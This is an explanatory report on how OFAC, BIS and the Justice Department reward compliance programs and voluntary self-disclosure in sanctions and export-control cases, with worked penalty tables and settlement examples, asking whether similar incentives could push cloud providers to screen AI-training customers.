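# Compliance Programs and Voluntary Self-Disclosure in Sanctions Enforcement, and Whether the Same Incentives Would Work on Cloud Providers

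## Sanctions, export controls and why firms are asked to report themselves

Economic sanctions and export controls are US laws that restrict whom a person or firm may do business with and what it may send abroad. The agencies that enforce them impose smaller penalties on a firm that had a working compliance program or made a voluntary self-disclosure, and prosecutors sometimes decline to charge such a firm. A compliance program is what a firm has in place to prevent and find violations, such as responsible staff, risk assessment, screening, audits and training. A voluntary self-disclosure is a firm's report of its own possible violation, made before the government learns of it and without a legal duty to report. Whether the same incentives would work on companies that rent out computing for AI is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how they work in sanctions and export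 control enforcement.

### What the laws forbid

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs dozens of sanctions programs. They most commonly bar the target from the US financial system and from transactions with US persons, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). The target can be a whole country, part of an industry or a single named individual. OFAC publishes the names on lists that anyone can search for free, chiefly the Specially Designated Nationals list, which has thousands of entries. Checking the list is not always enough, because OFAC also treats a company as off limits if people on the list own half of it or more, even if the company itself is not listed.

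IMG Academy, a boarding school and sports training center in Florida, broke these rules by charging tuition to two parents whom OFAC had listed for their ties to a Mexican drug cartel. The school signed yearly enrollment agreements with them between 2018 and 2022. OFAC (2026) counted 89 apparent violations, its term for conduct that it treats as a breach when it settles a case without a formal finding. Six were the enrollment agreements, and the other 83 were transactions to pay the bills. The parents had given full names that matched their entries on the list, but the school had never checked the names against it. The school agreed to pay $1.72 million.

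Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers regulations that require a government license for certain shipments, depending on the item, its destination and its recipient. BIS also maintains the Entity List, which identifies organizations that it has reason to think act against US national security or foreign policy interests. An exporter needs a license to send a listed organization any item that its listing covers.

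Applied Materials, a California company that makes machinery for chip factories, had sold equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC since SMIC's founding in 2000. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company then partly built its machines in Massachusetts, finished them at a subsidiary in South Korea and sent them to SMIC without a license. US export regulations apply to US-origin items anywhere, so routing the machines through Korea did not remove the license requirement. The shipments were worth about $126 million. BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million, which is twice that value and the most the statute allows. It is the second-highest penalty the bureau has ever imposed.

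### Civil and criminal liability

OFAC enforces sanctions and BIS enforces export controls, both through civil penalties. Either agency can fine a firm, and BIS can also take away its right to export. The Justice Department's National Security Division handles criminal cases under both bodies of law. Whether a violation is civil or criminal depends mostly on what the people involved knew and intended.

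OFAC can in many cases impose a civil fine on a firm that neither knew nor had reason to know it was breaking the rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023) provision for the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, any violation can bring a civil penalty. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. OFAC put the fixed sum at $377,700 per violation as of January 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Export control law is similar. The general civil penalty in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls does not mention a mental state, though a few of the specific offenses in that section do, such as dealing in goods that one knows were exported illegally.

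A violation of either statute is a crime only if it is willful, meaning roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum fine is $1 million, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison.

Fault still matters on the civil side because it affects how severely OFAC responds. In the IMG Academy case, OFAC accepted that the school may not have known that the parents were under sanctions but still held it liable, which shows that a firm can owe seven figures without proof that it meant to break the law. The school was not blameless, however, because OFAC found that it had shown reckless disregard for the rules by never screening anyone, and counted that as an aggravating factor.

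Because the civil and criminal tests differ, and because one sale can break both sanctions and export rules, a single course of conduct can bring two or three agencies to the door. The fullest example is Unicat, a Texas company that sold catalysts for oil refining and steelmaking. The Justice Department found that its former chief executive had caused it to make 23 unlawful sales to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba. Dealing with those customers violated sanctions, and shipping some of the catalysts from the United States violated export controls as well. Since the chief executive had acted deliberately, there were also crimes to deal with. Unicat ended up with three resolutions, which the agencies announced together in June 2025:

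| Agency | What Unicat agreed to |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Forfeit $3,325,052 under a non-prosecution agreement |
| OFAC | Pay $3,882,797 |
| BIS | Pay $391,183 |

Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors bring no charges as long as the firm pays and meets set conditions. The sums in the table total about $7.6 million, but Unicat's combined bill for the three was about $3.9 million, because OFAC agreed to count the forfeiture toward its own penalty and BIS agreed to count what Unicat paid OFAC. Unicat separately paid about $1.7 million in customs duties, taxes and fees that it had evaded on imports from China. The former chief executive pleaded guilty.

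The agencies involved vary from case to case. Applied Materials reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their reviews, which left only the civil settlement with BIS. Bosch, the German engineering group, dealt with both BIS and the Justice Department over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

Because of this division of labor, a firm that wants to come forward has to decide whom to tell. The law firm DLA Piper, in *DOJ National Security Division issues guidance on voluntary self-disclosures* (2026), advises that telling only a regulator such as OFAC or BIS generally does not count as a disclosure to prosecutors, although prosecutors have discretion to accept one made in good faith. A firm that finds a possible violation therefore has to guess early on whether it was a mistake or a crime.

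### Why the government depends on firms

Most violations look like ordinary business from the outside. The parents at IMG Academy paid largely by credit cards on file and by wire transfers from other people and companies, none of them under sanctions and most of them in Mexico. A bank handling one of those wires would have seen an unlisted payer sending money to a Florida school. The name that revealed the violation was on the enrollment agreement, in the school's own files.

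When employees hide a sale, even their firm may not know about it. Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, had a Russian subsidiary that filled 11 orders over four years for a plant that makes anti-aircraft missile systems. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes how employees in Russia allegedly concealed the buyer's identity from the company's compliance staff. The orders brought in less than $500,000, which would not stand out in a large company's accounts. At Unicat, the conspirators falsified export documents and financial records, and when the owners sold the business to the private equity firm White Deer, they assured the buyer that it had obeyed the sanctions. The scheme ran from about 2014 until 2021 and ended after the new chief executive visited Texas and learned of a pending deal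 with an Iranian customer.

The firm also holds most of the evidence. OFAC requires anyone who engages in transactions under its rules to keep full records for ten years, the same period it has to bring most cases. Both OFAC and BIS can subpoena documents. BIS built much of its case against Applied Materials from the company's internal papers, including a message in which a manager told staff to go "into hyper drive" on Korea, one day after BIS had told the company that certain shipments to SMIC needed a license. But a subpoena only helps an agency that already knows whom to send it to. Some evidence is also hard to get without the firm's cooperation. Extreme Networks handed over nearly 400,000 documents, supplied translations and made employees available for interviews. White Deer and Unicat gathered foreign-language material from overseas.

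The agencies are also too small to look for violations everywhere. In *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Potential Violations* (2023), a joint note by the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice, BIS said that fast-tracking minor disclosures would help it make better use of its "finite resources". In the same note, the Justice Department presented the addition of twenty-five prosecutors for sanctions evasion, export control violations and similar crimes as a significant increase. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes rising penalties and a slowdown in government training and outreach for firms. Firms therefore have to do more of the work of understanding the rules themselves.

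The government can also learn of violations without self-disclosure. Banks and others who block or reject a transaction because of sanctions must tell OFAC within ten business days. Individual whistleblowers can earn between 10 and 30 percent of the money that the government collects. Journalists also uncover cases, and Extreme Networks went to prosecutors only days before an article about its Russian sales came out. OFAC had opened its investigation of IMG Academy before the school told it anything. It is hard to say how much the government still misses, because the cases it publishes are the ones that came to light.

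### Prevention, self-disclosure and customer reports

People who praise "compliance incentives" often run together three activities that cost a firm different things and pay it back in different ways.

OFAC's regulations prohibit sanctions violations but do not require a formal compliance program, leaving each firm to decide how to comply. OFAC's 2019 framework strongly encourages a program with at least five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. The most common control is software that checks customers and transactions against the sanctions lists. These measures do not guarantee compliance. Applied Materials had a compliance program and had applied for more than 1,100 export licenses. Bosch also had trade compliance staff, but the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide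 Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes them as "ill-equipped" to give accurate guidance on the relevant rule, and the unlawful sales continued for four years.

When a firm fails to prevent a sanctions violation, it can still report the violation to OFAC, but not every such report qualifies as a voluntary self-disclosure. IMG Academy informed OFAC of its violations as soon as it became aware of them, but it got no credit for voluntary self-disclosure because OFAC was already investigating. Similarly, if a bank blocks a payment and files the report required by law, the firm behind the payment can no longer make a qualifying disclosure of it to OFAC, even if the firm doesn't know about the bank's report.

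Prevention and self-disclosure also affect each other. A firm that audits itself well will find more violations and then have to decide what to do about them, which might tempt a cynical manager not to look. In their note, the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice warn that a firm cannot escape the decision by "self-blinding". They add that when BIS sets a penalty, it considers how well a compliance program finds and fixes its own gaps.

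A customer report is a firm's report to the government about its customer's conduct, whether or not the firm itself broke a rule. Sanctions law requires some of these, namely reports on blocked and rejected transactions, but the rewards for volunteering one are much weaker. Under a policy that BIS set out in April 2023, a firm that reports someone else's violation can earn credit if the tip leads to an enforcement action and the firm later faces an enforcement action itself, even an unrelated one. The credit is therefore useful only to a firm that expects to face enforcement some day. Whistleblower awards do pay cash, but they go to individuals rather than firms.

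Firms disclose their own violations because they fear a penalty, and credit for disclosure reduces that penalty. A firm that has done nothing wrong has no penalty to reduce, and reporting a customer could lose it business. Evidence that leniency gets firms to confess therefore does not show that it would get them to report their customers.

### The question about cloud providers

A cloud provider rents computing in its data centers to remote customers, some of whom use it to train AI models. Suppose some of that training is prohibited, meaning that it breaches a legal ban or license requirement, whether one in force now or one set by a future law or agreement. Cloud providers could screen their customers by checking who they are, who owns them and what they want the computing for. Would penalty credit like that of OFAC, BIS and the Justice Department lead providers to do this and to report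 the customers they suspect?

The agencies' written rules and settled cases help show what a firm can expect in return for good behavior. Economic models help explain when a firm benefits from reporting itself, and experiments and field studies test whether people and firms respond as the models predict. How much of this applies to cloud providers depends on the law and practice of cloud computing, and first on whether a provider has any liability of its own to reduce and whether it can tell what its customers are doing.

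## How OFAC weighs a compliance program and a self-disclosure

OFAC publishes its method for setting civil fines, so a firm that finds a violation can roughly estimate its fine before deciding what to do. The method is in OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), which it wrote as an appendix to its regulations after Congress sharply raised the maximum sanctions penalties in 2007. Under the Guidelines, a voluntary self-disclosure cuts the starting figure for a fine by at least half. A compliance program may also lower the fine, but OFAC has declined to say by how much.

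OFAC calculates a fine only after deciding that a fine is the right response. It can instead take no action, send a cautionary letter, or issue a Finding of Violation, which puts a breach on record without a fine. It can also refer a case to prosecutors. OFAC chooses among these responses using a list of considerations called the General Factors, which it uses again to raise or lower the fine.

### From the statutory maximum to a base penalty

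The statutory maximum penalty for each violation is usually the greater of $377,700 or twice the transaction's value. Every prohibited payment or shipment can count as a separate violation, so the maximum for a whole case can be much higher.

OFAC's Director or Deputy Director then decides whether the case is egregious, the category for the most serious violations. They look mainly at whether the firm acted willfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew or had reason to know about the conduct. They also give substantial weight to the harm done to the sanctions program and to the firm's characteristics, such as its size and sophistication. OFAC has no formula for combining these factors. It expected most cases to be non-egregious.

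OFAC sets the base penalty, the starting figure before any adjustment, according to whether the case is egregious and whether the firm made a voluntary self-disclosure. In an egregious case, the base penalty is the statutory maximum, or half of it if the firm disclosed. In a non-egregious case that the firm did not disclose, OFAC uses a schedule that sets the base penalty according to the value of each transaction. If the firm did disclose, the base penalty is half the value of the transaction, up to a cap of $188,850.

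OFAC has raised the top steps of the schedule since 2009. The current cap and the threshold for the top step appear in Mr. Sanctions' *Did OFAC Just Change How Sanctions Penalties Work* (2026), an explainer that the AI model Claude wrote for a blog on sanctions compliance. With those figures, the base penalties for one non-egregious violation are:

| Value of the transaction | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
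|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $1,000 | Under $500 |
| $1,000 to under $10,000 | $10,000 | $500 to $5,000 |
| $10,000 to under $25,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 to $12,500 |
| $25,000 to under $50,000 | $50,000 | $12,500 to $25,000 |
| $50,000 to under $100,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| $100,000 to under $200,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| $200,000 or more | $377,700 | $100,000 to $188,850 |

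Disclosure halves the base penalty in egregious cases and cuts it by more than half in most others. In a non-egregious case, a $5,000 transaction has a base penalty of $10,000 if the firm did not disclose it and $2,500 if it did, a cut of 75 percent. For a $1,000 transaction the cut is 95 percent, while for one of $9,999 it is just over 50 percent. The size of the discount therefore depends partly on where a transaction falls within its penalty band, which has nothing to do with how useful the disclosure was to OFAC. One group that commented on the draft Guidelines asked OFAC to narrow the gap between disclosed and undisclosed cases. OFAC refused because it wanted the gap to encourage disclosure.

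Suppose a company makes ten sales of $150,000 each to a sanctioned buyer. Twice the value of each sale is $300,000, which is less than $377,700, so the fixed sum sets the maximum. The base penalty for all ten is then:

| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious | 10 × $75,000 = $750,000 | 10 × $200,000 = $2,000,000 |
| Egregious | 10 × $188,850 = $1,888,500 | 10 × $377,700 = $3,777,000 |

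Disclosure saves this company $1.25 million in a non-egregious case and almost $1.9 million in an egregious one. But whether OFAC finds the case egregious changes the penalty by about as much. If the company discloses and OFAC finds the case egregious, the base penalty is $1,888,500, only slightly lower than if the company had not disclosed and OFAC had found the case non-egregious.

For larger transactions, the egregiousness finding affects the penalty more than disclosure does. If each sale were worth $1 million, the statutory maximum would be $2 million per violation. Disclosing an egregious violation would reduce the base penalty to $1 million, whereas a non-egregious finding would reduce it to $377,700 even without disclosure. A firm with big contracts therefore has more to gain from convincing OFAC that it was not reckless than from reporting itself.

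### What counts as a voluntary self-disclosure

OFAC defines a voluntary self-disclosure as a notification that a firm initiates before or at the same time as OFAC, or any other federal, state or local agency, discovers the violation or a "substantially similar" one. Violations are substantially similar if they belong to the same series or the same pattern of conduct. So once an agency has found one improper payment, a firm usually can't earn credit by reporting others in the same series.

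According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014), Bank of America agreed to pay $16,562,700 over apparent violations of several sanctions programs. The bank had found most of them while fixing a fault in its screening and had reported them to OFAC, but OFAC decided that those reports did not qualify as voluntary self-disclosures.

The following also disqualify a report:

- A third party blocked or rejected the transaction, had a duty to tell OFAC about it, and did so.
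- The report contains false or misleading information.
- The report is materially incomplete, even after the firm has had a chance to supplement it.
- A government agency ordered the firm to report, or merely suggested it.
- An employee made the report without authorization from senior management.
- The firm was answering a subpoena or other inquiry from OFAC, or applying for a license.

Third-party reports caused the most argument. Eight of the eleven sets of comments OFAC received dealt with the definition of self-disclosure, and many of those commenters objected that a firm could come forward in good faith and lose its credit because of a bank's report the firm knew nothing about. OFAC answered that it offers the credit to learn about violations it would not otherwise hear of. When a bank files a required report on a blocked payment, OFAC already has a lead and can subpoena the remaining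 information. OFAC also said it had no practical way to judge whether a firm was acting in good faith.

A firm that discloses a blocked or rejected payment loses its self-disclosure credit if the bank files its required report before OFAC makes its final decision, even if the firm disclosed first. If the bank never files that report, the firm keeps the credit.

Banks, exporters and securities firms each complained that this exclusion singled out their own industry. OFAC replied that the complaints weakened one another. That reply is a bit glib, since all of them could be right. Exporters get paid through banks, and banks block and reject the payments. OFAC's stronger argument is that rewarding firms for information it already has would be wasteful.

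The definition is fairly forgiving on most other points. The firm does not have to admit that it broke the law. It can notify OFAC before it finishes investigating, as long as a detailed report follows within a reasonable time. A disclosure to another agency may also count, at OFAC's discretion. When one commenter worried that firms would report conduct that turned out to be legal, OFAC said it would rather have too many reports than too few. It estimated at the time that about 125 firms and individuals a year would use the process.

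### Adjusting the base penalty

After OFAC sets the base penalty, it considers the General Factors. Any of them can raise or lower the fine, but the fine cannot exceed the statutory maximum.

| Factor | What OFAC considers |
|---|---|
| A. Willfulness or recklessness | Knowledge that the conduct was illegal, ignored warning signs, concealment, repetition, involvement of managers |
| B. Awareness | Whether managers knew of the conduct or had reason to know |
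| C. Harm | Benefit to the sanctioned party, whether OFAC would have licensed the deal, any humanitarian purpose |
| D. The firm itself | Sophistication, size and finances, volume of business, sanctions history over the previous five years |
| E. Compliance program | Whether a program existed at the time, and how adequate it was |
| F. Remedial response | Whether the firm stopped at once, found the cause, improved its controls and looked for other violations |
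| G. Cooperation | Disclosure, and how complete and prompt the firm's answers were |
| H. Timing | Whether the violation came immediately after a new rule or listing |
| I. Other enforcement | What other agencies have done about the same conduct |
| J. Deterrence | The likely effect on the firm and on others in its industry |
| K. Anything else | Decided case by case |

OFAC specifies percentages for only two of the adjustments. A firm that cooperates substantially but has no qualifying self-disclosure generally gets 25 to 40 percent off the base penalty. A first violation generally gets up to 25 percent off, and a violation counts as a first if the firm has had no penalty notice or Finding of Violation in the previous five years. OFAC treats similar violations in one case as a single first violation, so the reduction applies to all of them.

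Firms whose conduct reached OFAC by another route can still receive a discount for cooperating. OFAC set it to provide "much (but not all)" of the benefit of a self-disclosure, and even the full 40 percent is less than the 50 percent or more that disclosure earns. In the example of the ten sales, a company that did not disclose but cooperated fully would go from $2,000,000 to $1,200,000 in a non-egregious case, while a company that disclosed would start at $750,000. The disclosing company may receive a further discount for cooperation, but OFAC warned that this could be below the usual 25 to 40 percent, since a self-disclosure already has to include a full account.

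Both percentages apply to the base penalty, so they seem to add together. If this was also the company's first violation and it received the full 25 percent, it would pay $700,000 without disclosure and $562,500 with it. That $137,500 difference is much smaller than the difference between the base penalties. A firm that expects to cooperate well if caught might reasonably value disclosure at far less than $1.25 million, even before considering the chance that it would never be caught.

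### The Sanctions Penalties Regulations of 2026

OFAC reorganized its penalty rules in September 2026 by issuing new regulations, 31 CFR Part 505. As Mr. Sanctions explains, Part 505 puts in one place the penalty procedures for programs under the main sanctions statute, along with the criminal penalties of the United Nations Participation Act. Until now, each sanctions program has had its own nearly identical penalty section. OFAC plans to replace more than 100 of these sections with references to Part 505.

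OFAC first sends the firm a Pre-Penalty Notice that proposes a fine. The firm has 30 days to respond, after which OFAC can issue a Penalty Notice. If the firm does not pay, OFAC can refer the matter to the Justice Department. A firm that disagrees with the penalty has to go to a federal district court, because OFAC offers no hearing. A firm can also settle at any point before the Penalty Notice, and OFAC generally applies the same principles to settlements as to penalties. Part 505 also commits OFAC to publishing penalties and settlements at least monthly and to stating whether the firm disclosed the violation.

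Part 505 did not change the penalty amounts. The egregiousness test, base penalties, General Factors and percentages remain in the Guidelines, and the new rule refers to them. OFAC did not take public comments on Part 505 because it regarded the rule as procedural. Sanctions under older or separate statutes also keep their own rules. For Cuba, the maximum penalty is $111,308 per violation, and a firm can have a hearing before an administrative law judge. Under the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act, the maximum is $1,876,699.

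### What a compliance program is worth

The 2009 Guidelines contain little about what a good compliance program looks like, apart from a matrix that banks can use to rate their own risk. A stable, well-known local clientele is low risk on the matrix, and a large, changing international one is high risk. A wide range of electronic services that includes accounts opened over the internet is also high risk. OFAC added the missing guidance in 2019 with its framework and the five components named earlier.

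Management commitment means appointing a sanctions compliance officer who has enough staff, money and authority and a direct line to senior management, and making sure employees can report misconduct without fear of reprisal. The risk assessment is a review of where the firm might encounter sanctioned parties, such as through customers, suppliers, middlemen, locations or a company it is about to buy. Internal controls are the written procedures and screening software, which a firm should tailor to its own risks and test routinely. Auditors should be independent of the activities they audit. Training should take place at least once a year and fit each employee's job, and the firm should check that employees have understood it.

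The framework also has a list of ten "root causes" that OFAC had seen in past cases:

1. The firm had no formal sanctions compliance program.
2. It misread the rules, or thought they did not apply to it.
3. Its American staff approved or otherwise helped with deals between its foreign offices and sanctioned parties.
4. It bought American goods and sent them on to sanctioned people or countries.
5. It ran payments for such business through American banks.
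6. Its screening software was out of date or missed variant spellings, such as "Kuba" for Cuba.
7. It did not look closely enough at its customers, for instance at who owned them.
8. It scattered compliance across offices that applied the rules differently.
9. It used unusual payment or business methods, often to hide something.
10. Individual employees, particularly managers, caused the violation or hid it from compliance staff.

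The list helps show what a compliance program can and can't do. Better software would help with missed spellings, but it would do little about a manager who is determined to make a sale and knows how the software works.

An effective program can lower a fine under Factor E, because it existed when the violation happened, and again under Factor F, if it led the firm to fix the problem. Factor E also bears on whether OFAC imposes a fine at all. OFAC can also consider the program when it decides whether a case is egregious, which is probably where a program can save the most money. In the example of the ten sales, a non-egregious finding lowers the base penalty without self-disclosure from $3,777,000 to $2,000,000, and the drop is much steeper for bigger transactions.

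All of this is at OFAC's discretion. Its regulations do not require a compliance program, and having one is not a defense and does not earn a fixed reduction in the penalty.

OFAC does not require firms to have a compliance program, but it has often counted the lack of one as an aggravating factor after a violation. OFAC can also write program requirements into a settlement, and these bind the firm that signed it.

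One commenter asked OFAC to promise not to hold a firm responsible for "rogue employees" if the firm had a reasonable compliance program. OFAC refused, saying it would consider the program but also the employee's position, how long the conduct lasted and who else should have noticed. It also rejected a suggestion to give less weight to harm and more to compliance when judging banks. A firm that does most things right can therefore still be fined for a transaction its program failed to stop.

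OFAC also deliberately chose not to set a fixed discount. A commenter proposed a set reduction for remedial measures, perhaps 10 to 25 percent, and asked OFAC to explain how other factors, including a firm's compliance program, would change the fine. OFAC declined to set percentages for anything except cooperation and first violations, saying that remedial measures vary too widely. This approach makes sense for compliance programs as well, because a flat discount would reward a program that exists only on paper as much as one that works. But it also means that a compliance officer asking for a bigger budget can't tell the board how much the money would save in penalties, while a lawyer recommending disclosure can show the board the reduction in a table.

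### Two cases of faulty screening

Two settlements from October 2026 show how OFAC treats firms that did screen, but badly.

Pegasus Worldwide Logistics is a California freight forwarder with about a dozen employees. OFAC announced in its *Settlement Agreement* (2026) that Pegasus would pay $175,015 for helping to import a machine from a sanctioned supplier and for failing to answer a subpoena fully. The details come from *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026), Mr. Sanctions' summary of OFAC's enforcement release. OFAC had listed the supplier, a Chinese pill press maker called Youli, in May 2023 over the drug trade. Youli then changed its name but kept the phone number and email address that were on OFAC's list.

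Pegasus had a policy that would have caught this. It required employees to check names, addresses, emails and phone numbers against the list. An employee checked only the new company name and found no match, even though Pegasus had been writing to the listed email address. The policy also did not specify when to screen, and Pegasus screened just before the machine left China, after it had already helped arrange the shipment. When customs officers detained the machine and named OFAC as the responsible agency, Pegasus did not look into it, which OFAC called reckless disregard.

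The machine cost $5,950 and filled sugar packets, and OFAC found that the American buyer had a legitimate use for it.

The case was non-egregious and Pegasus had not disclosed it, so the base penalty of $205,900 came from the schedule. OFAC did not publish a breakdown, but the figures in the case suggest one. The four sanctions violations may have been the machine, a payment of $146.33 to a shipping agent, import fees of $1,463.55 and a payment of $2,358.62 from the buyer. The schedule amounts for these would total $31,000, leaving $174,900, which is exactly $29,150 for each of the six subpoena violations, one for each month in which Pegasus's answer stayed incomplete. (The 2009 Guidelines allowed up to $20,000 a month for this, before later adjustments for inflation.) On this reading, the base penalty for telling OFAC that it had no relevant records was more than five times the base penalty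 for dealing with Youli.

OFAC then reduced the penalty by 15 percent, or $30,885, because Pegasus had made extensive improvements and promised to report more to OFAC in future.

Bank of America had a far more elaborate system and received no reduction. It agreed to pay $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations between 2021 and 2025, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). Most of the apparent violations involved software that chose intermediary banks for cross-border payments from a vendor's directory. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the directory still included banks that OFAC had blocked. The bank screened the payments, but 403 of them, worth $14.3 million, went through. Sometimes the filter was out of date, and sometimes an analyst dismissed a real match as a false alarm. An "alert suppression rule" then automatically released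 any later payment that matched an alert an analyst had already cleared.

Other failures were more basic. The customer screening system gave low or medium priority to people whose name and date of birth exactly matched those of a sanctioned person, and three such people made 31 transactions. For about a month in 2023, the bank screened against an old list because of a vendor's mistake, and OFAC held the bank responsible for the six transactions that went through as a result.

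The bank's conduct after it found the problem seems to have hurt it more than its imperfect software did. The bank knew from March 2022 that blocked banks were in its directory, and it told OFAC more than once that it was investigating. Yet it ran only one narrow review of past payments and did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025. It also gave OFAC incomplete answers. Because the settlement equals the base penalty, Mr. Sanctions concludes that the bank earned no credit for cooperation or remedial measures.

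OFAC gave the bank some credit for disclosure, accepting 62 of the 475 violations as voluntary self-disclosures. These included 26 payments for a ship management company that went through on one day in February 2025 after the sanctions list failed to update. The bank had reviewed and reported those payments itself. For the other 413 violations, OFAC used the schedule. If every transaction had qualified as a self-disclosure, the base penalty could not have exceeded $7.4 million, half the transactions' total value of about $14.8 million, so the missing disclosures cost the bank at least $4.2 million.

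The egregiousness finding mattered much more. If OFAC had found the case egregious, the base penalty would have been more than $167 million, even with the 62 disclosures.

Bank of America also paid for its compliance failures under another law. Its OFAC settlement made up about 1 percent of the more than $1.21 billion in penalties that the U.S. Treasury announced against the bank that day. Nearly all the rest came from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act against money laundering. FinCEN credited $750 million of its $1.2 billion penalty to a bank regulator's own penalty for an ineffective compliance program, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

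The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to have a compliance program. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) lists the required elements as internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, training, and checks on customers, which overlap heavily with OFAC's five. A bank whose program falls short has broken that law even if no one finds a prohibited payment, whereas OFAC has to find the prohibited payments and count them.

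## What the Commerce and Justice Departments promise firms that come forward

OFAC's discount applies only to OFAC's own fine. A firm that may also have broken export controls or committed a crime has two more offers to consider. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, offers a similar discount, and since April 2023 its policy has also been to treat a decision not to disclose as a reason for a larger penalty. The Justice Department can offer not to prosecute, which neither civil agency can do.

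### Disclosing to BIS

*Part 764* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) export regulations sets out the procedure. A firm should first send BIS's Office of Export Enforcement a short notice, as soon as possible after discovering the violation, with a contact person and a general description of what went wrong. The firm then has 180 days to send a full account of what it shipped, what the goods were worth, who was involved and how the violation happened, with supporting invoices, licenses and correspondence. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports, and the firm has to certify that its account is true.

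If the firm meets the deadline, BIS treats everything in the full account as disclosed on the date of the first notice, including violations the notice did not mention. A firm can therefore come forward early and keep investigating without losing credit if someone else tips off BIS in the meantime. A firm that misses the deadline may lose some or all of the credit. BIS can grant more time, but it may ask the firm to agree to pause the statute of limitations in return.

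BIS gives credit only if it receives the information before a US government agency has both learned much the same thing from another source and opened an inquiry into it. As the BIS rule is worded, an exporter would not lose its credit because of a bank report that no agency had followed up. OFAC is stricter, since an agency's discovery of the violation is enough to end the credit.

Another rule discourages exporters from staying quiet. Anyone who knows that an item left the country illegally may not sell, transport, finance or service it. A manufacturer that discovers one of its machines at a prohibited customer therefore can't lawfully keep servicing it. BIS can give permission, but the manufacturer has to disclose the violation to ask for it. For a company with long service contracts, the chance to get that permission may matter as much as the discount.

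A firm that discloses a violation to BIS can still be prosecuted, because BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department. BIS would tell prosecutors about the disclosure, but they would decide how much weight to give it.

### Minor and significant violations

BIS handles disclosures on two tracks, which it introduced in policy memos from 2022 onward and wrote into its regulations in September 2024. Both tracks were still in the regulations in December 2025.

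The quick track is for minor or technical violations, meaning those with no aggravating factors. Examples are an immaterial error in an export filing, records lost in a flood, and the use of one license exception when another would have covered the shipment. The firm can send a brief description, even as a spreadsheet, and can bundle a quarter's worth into one submission. BIS generally responds within 60 days, either by taking no action or by sending a warning letter.

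A violation with even one aggravating factor counts as significant and requires the full account. BIS assigns an agent and a lawyer to potentially significant cases. It may still take no action or send a warning, but it can also seek a settlement, bring formal charges or refer the matter to prosecutors. A firm that is unsure whether its violation is significant should submit the full account.

BIS also has an intermediate penalty for cases that are too serious for a warning but are not egregious and did no serious harm to national security. It issues an order that would take away the firm's export rights and suspends it on conditions such as training or improvements to the compliance program. The firm pays nothing, but it has a strong reason to meet the conditions.

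### The 2024 change to the base penalty

BIS used to set base penalties much as OFAC does, with a schedule and low caps for non-egregious cases. It abolished both in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). The base penalty in a non-egregious case can now be as high as the full value of the transaction, or half of that value if the firm disclosed. The table gives the highest base penalty for a single non-egregious violation under the old and new rules:

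| Value of the transaction | Disclosed, old rule | Disclosed, new rule | Not disclosed, old rule | Not disclosed, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 million | $125,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| $100 million | $125,000 | $50 million | $250,000 | $100 million |

BIS said that the old caps produced penalties too small to deter violations or to make firms invest properly in compliance. In the bottom row, for example, the cap on a $100 million sale is $125,000, or 0.125% of the sale.

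The effect on disclosure is less clear. On a $100 million sale, the maximum reduction in the base penalty for disclosing has risen from $125,000 to $50 million. But a firm that discloses may also have to pay 400 times as much as before, and it has to weigh that penalty against the chance that nobody finds out. On a $100,000 sale, the reduction has shrunk from $120,000 to $50,000, because the old schedule rounded up the penalty for firms that had not disclosed and the new rule does not. BIS seems to have made the change mainly to deter violations.

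In egregious cases the base penalty can reach the statutory maximum, or half the maximum if the firm voluntarily disclosed the violation. In 2024 the maximum was $364,992 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater.

BIS also removed the percentages it had attached to some mitigating factors, such as up to 25 percent off for a first violation. It complained that firms had come to feel entitled to these reductions even when there were aggravating factors. As a result, a firm can calculate BIS's maximum base penalty but has little idea how far BIS will move from there. OFAC has kept its percentages.

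BIS no longer limits its review of a firm's regulatory record to the five years before the violation. It may also consider agreements with prosecutors that fall short of a conviction, including non-prosecution agreements.

### Silence, tips and compliance spending

Before BIS changed its policy, a firm that found a significant violation and kept quiet gave up the credit for disclosing it but risked nothing more. Under a note in the penalty guidelines, failure to disclose did not count as concealment. In April 2023 BIS announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. In 2024 it wrote this into its regulations and deleted the note. If a firm makes that decision, BIS can now raise the penalty, or bring charges where it might otherwise have sent a warning letter. BIS also considers the decision when it judges the firm's compliance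 program.

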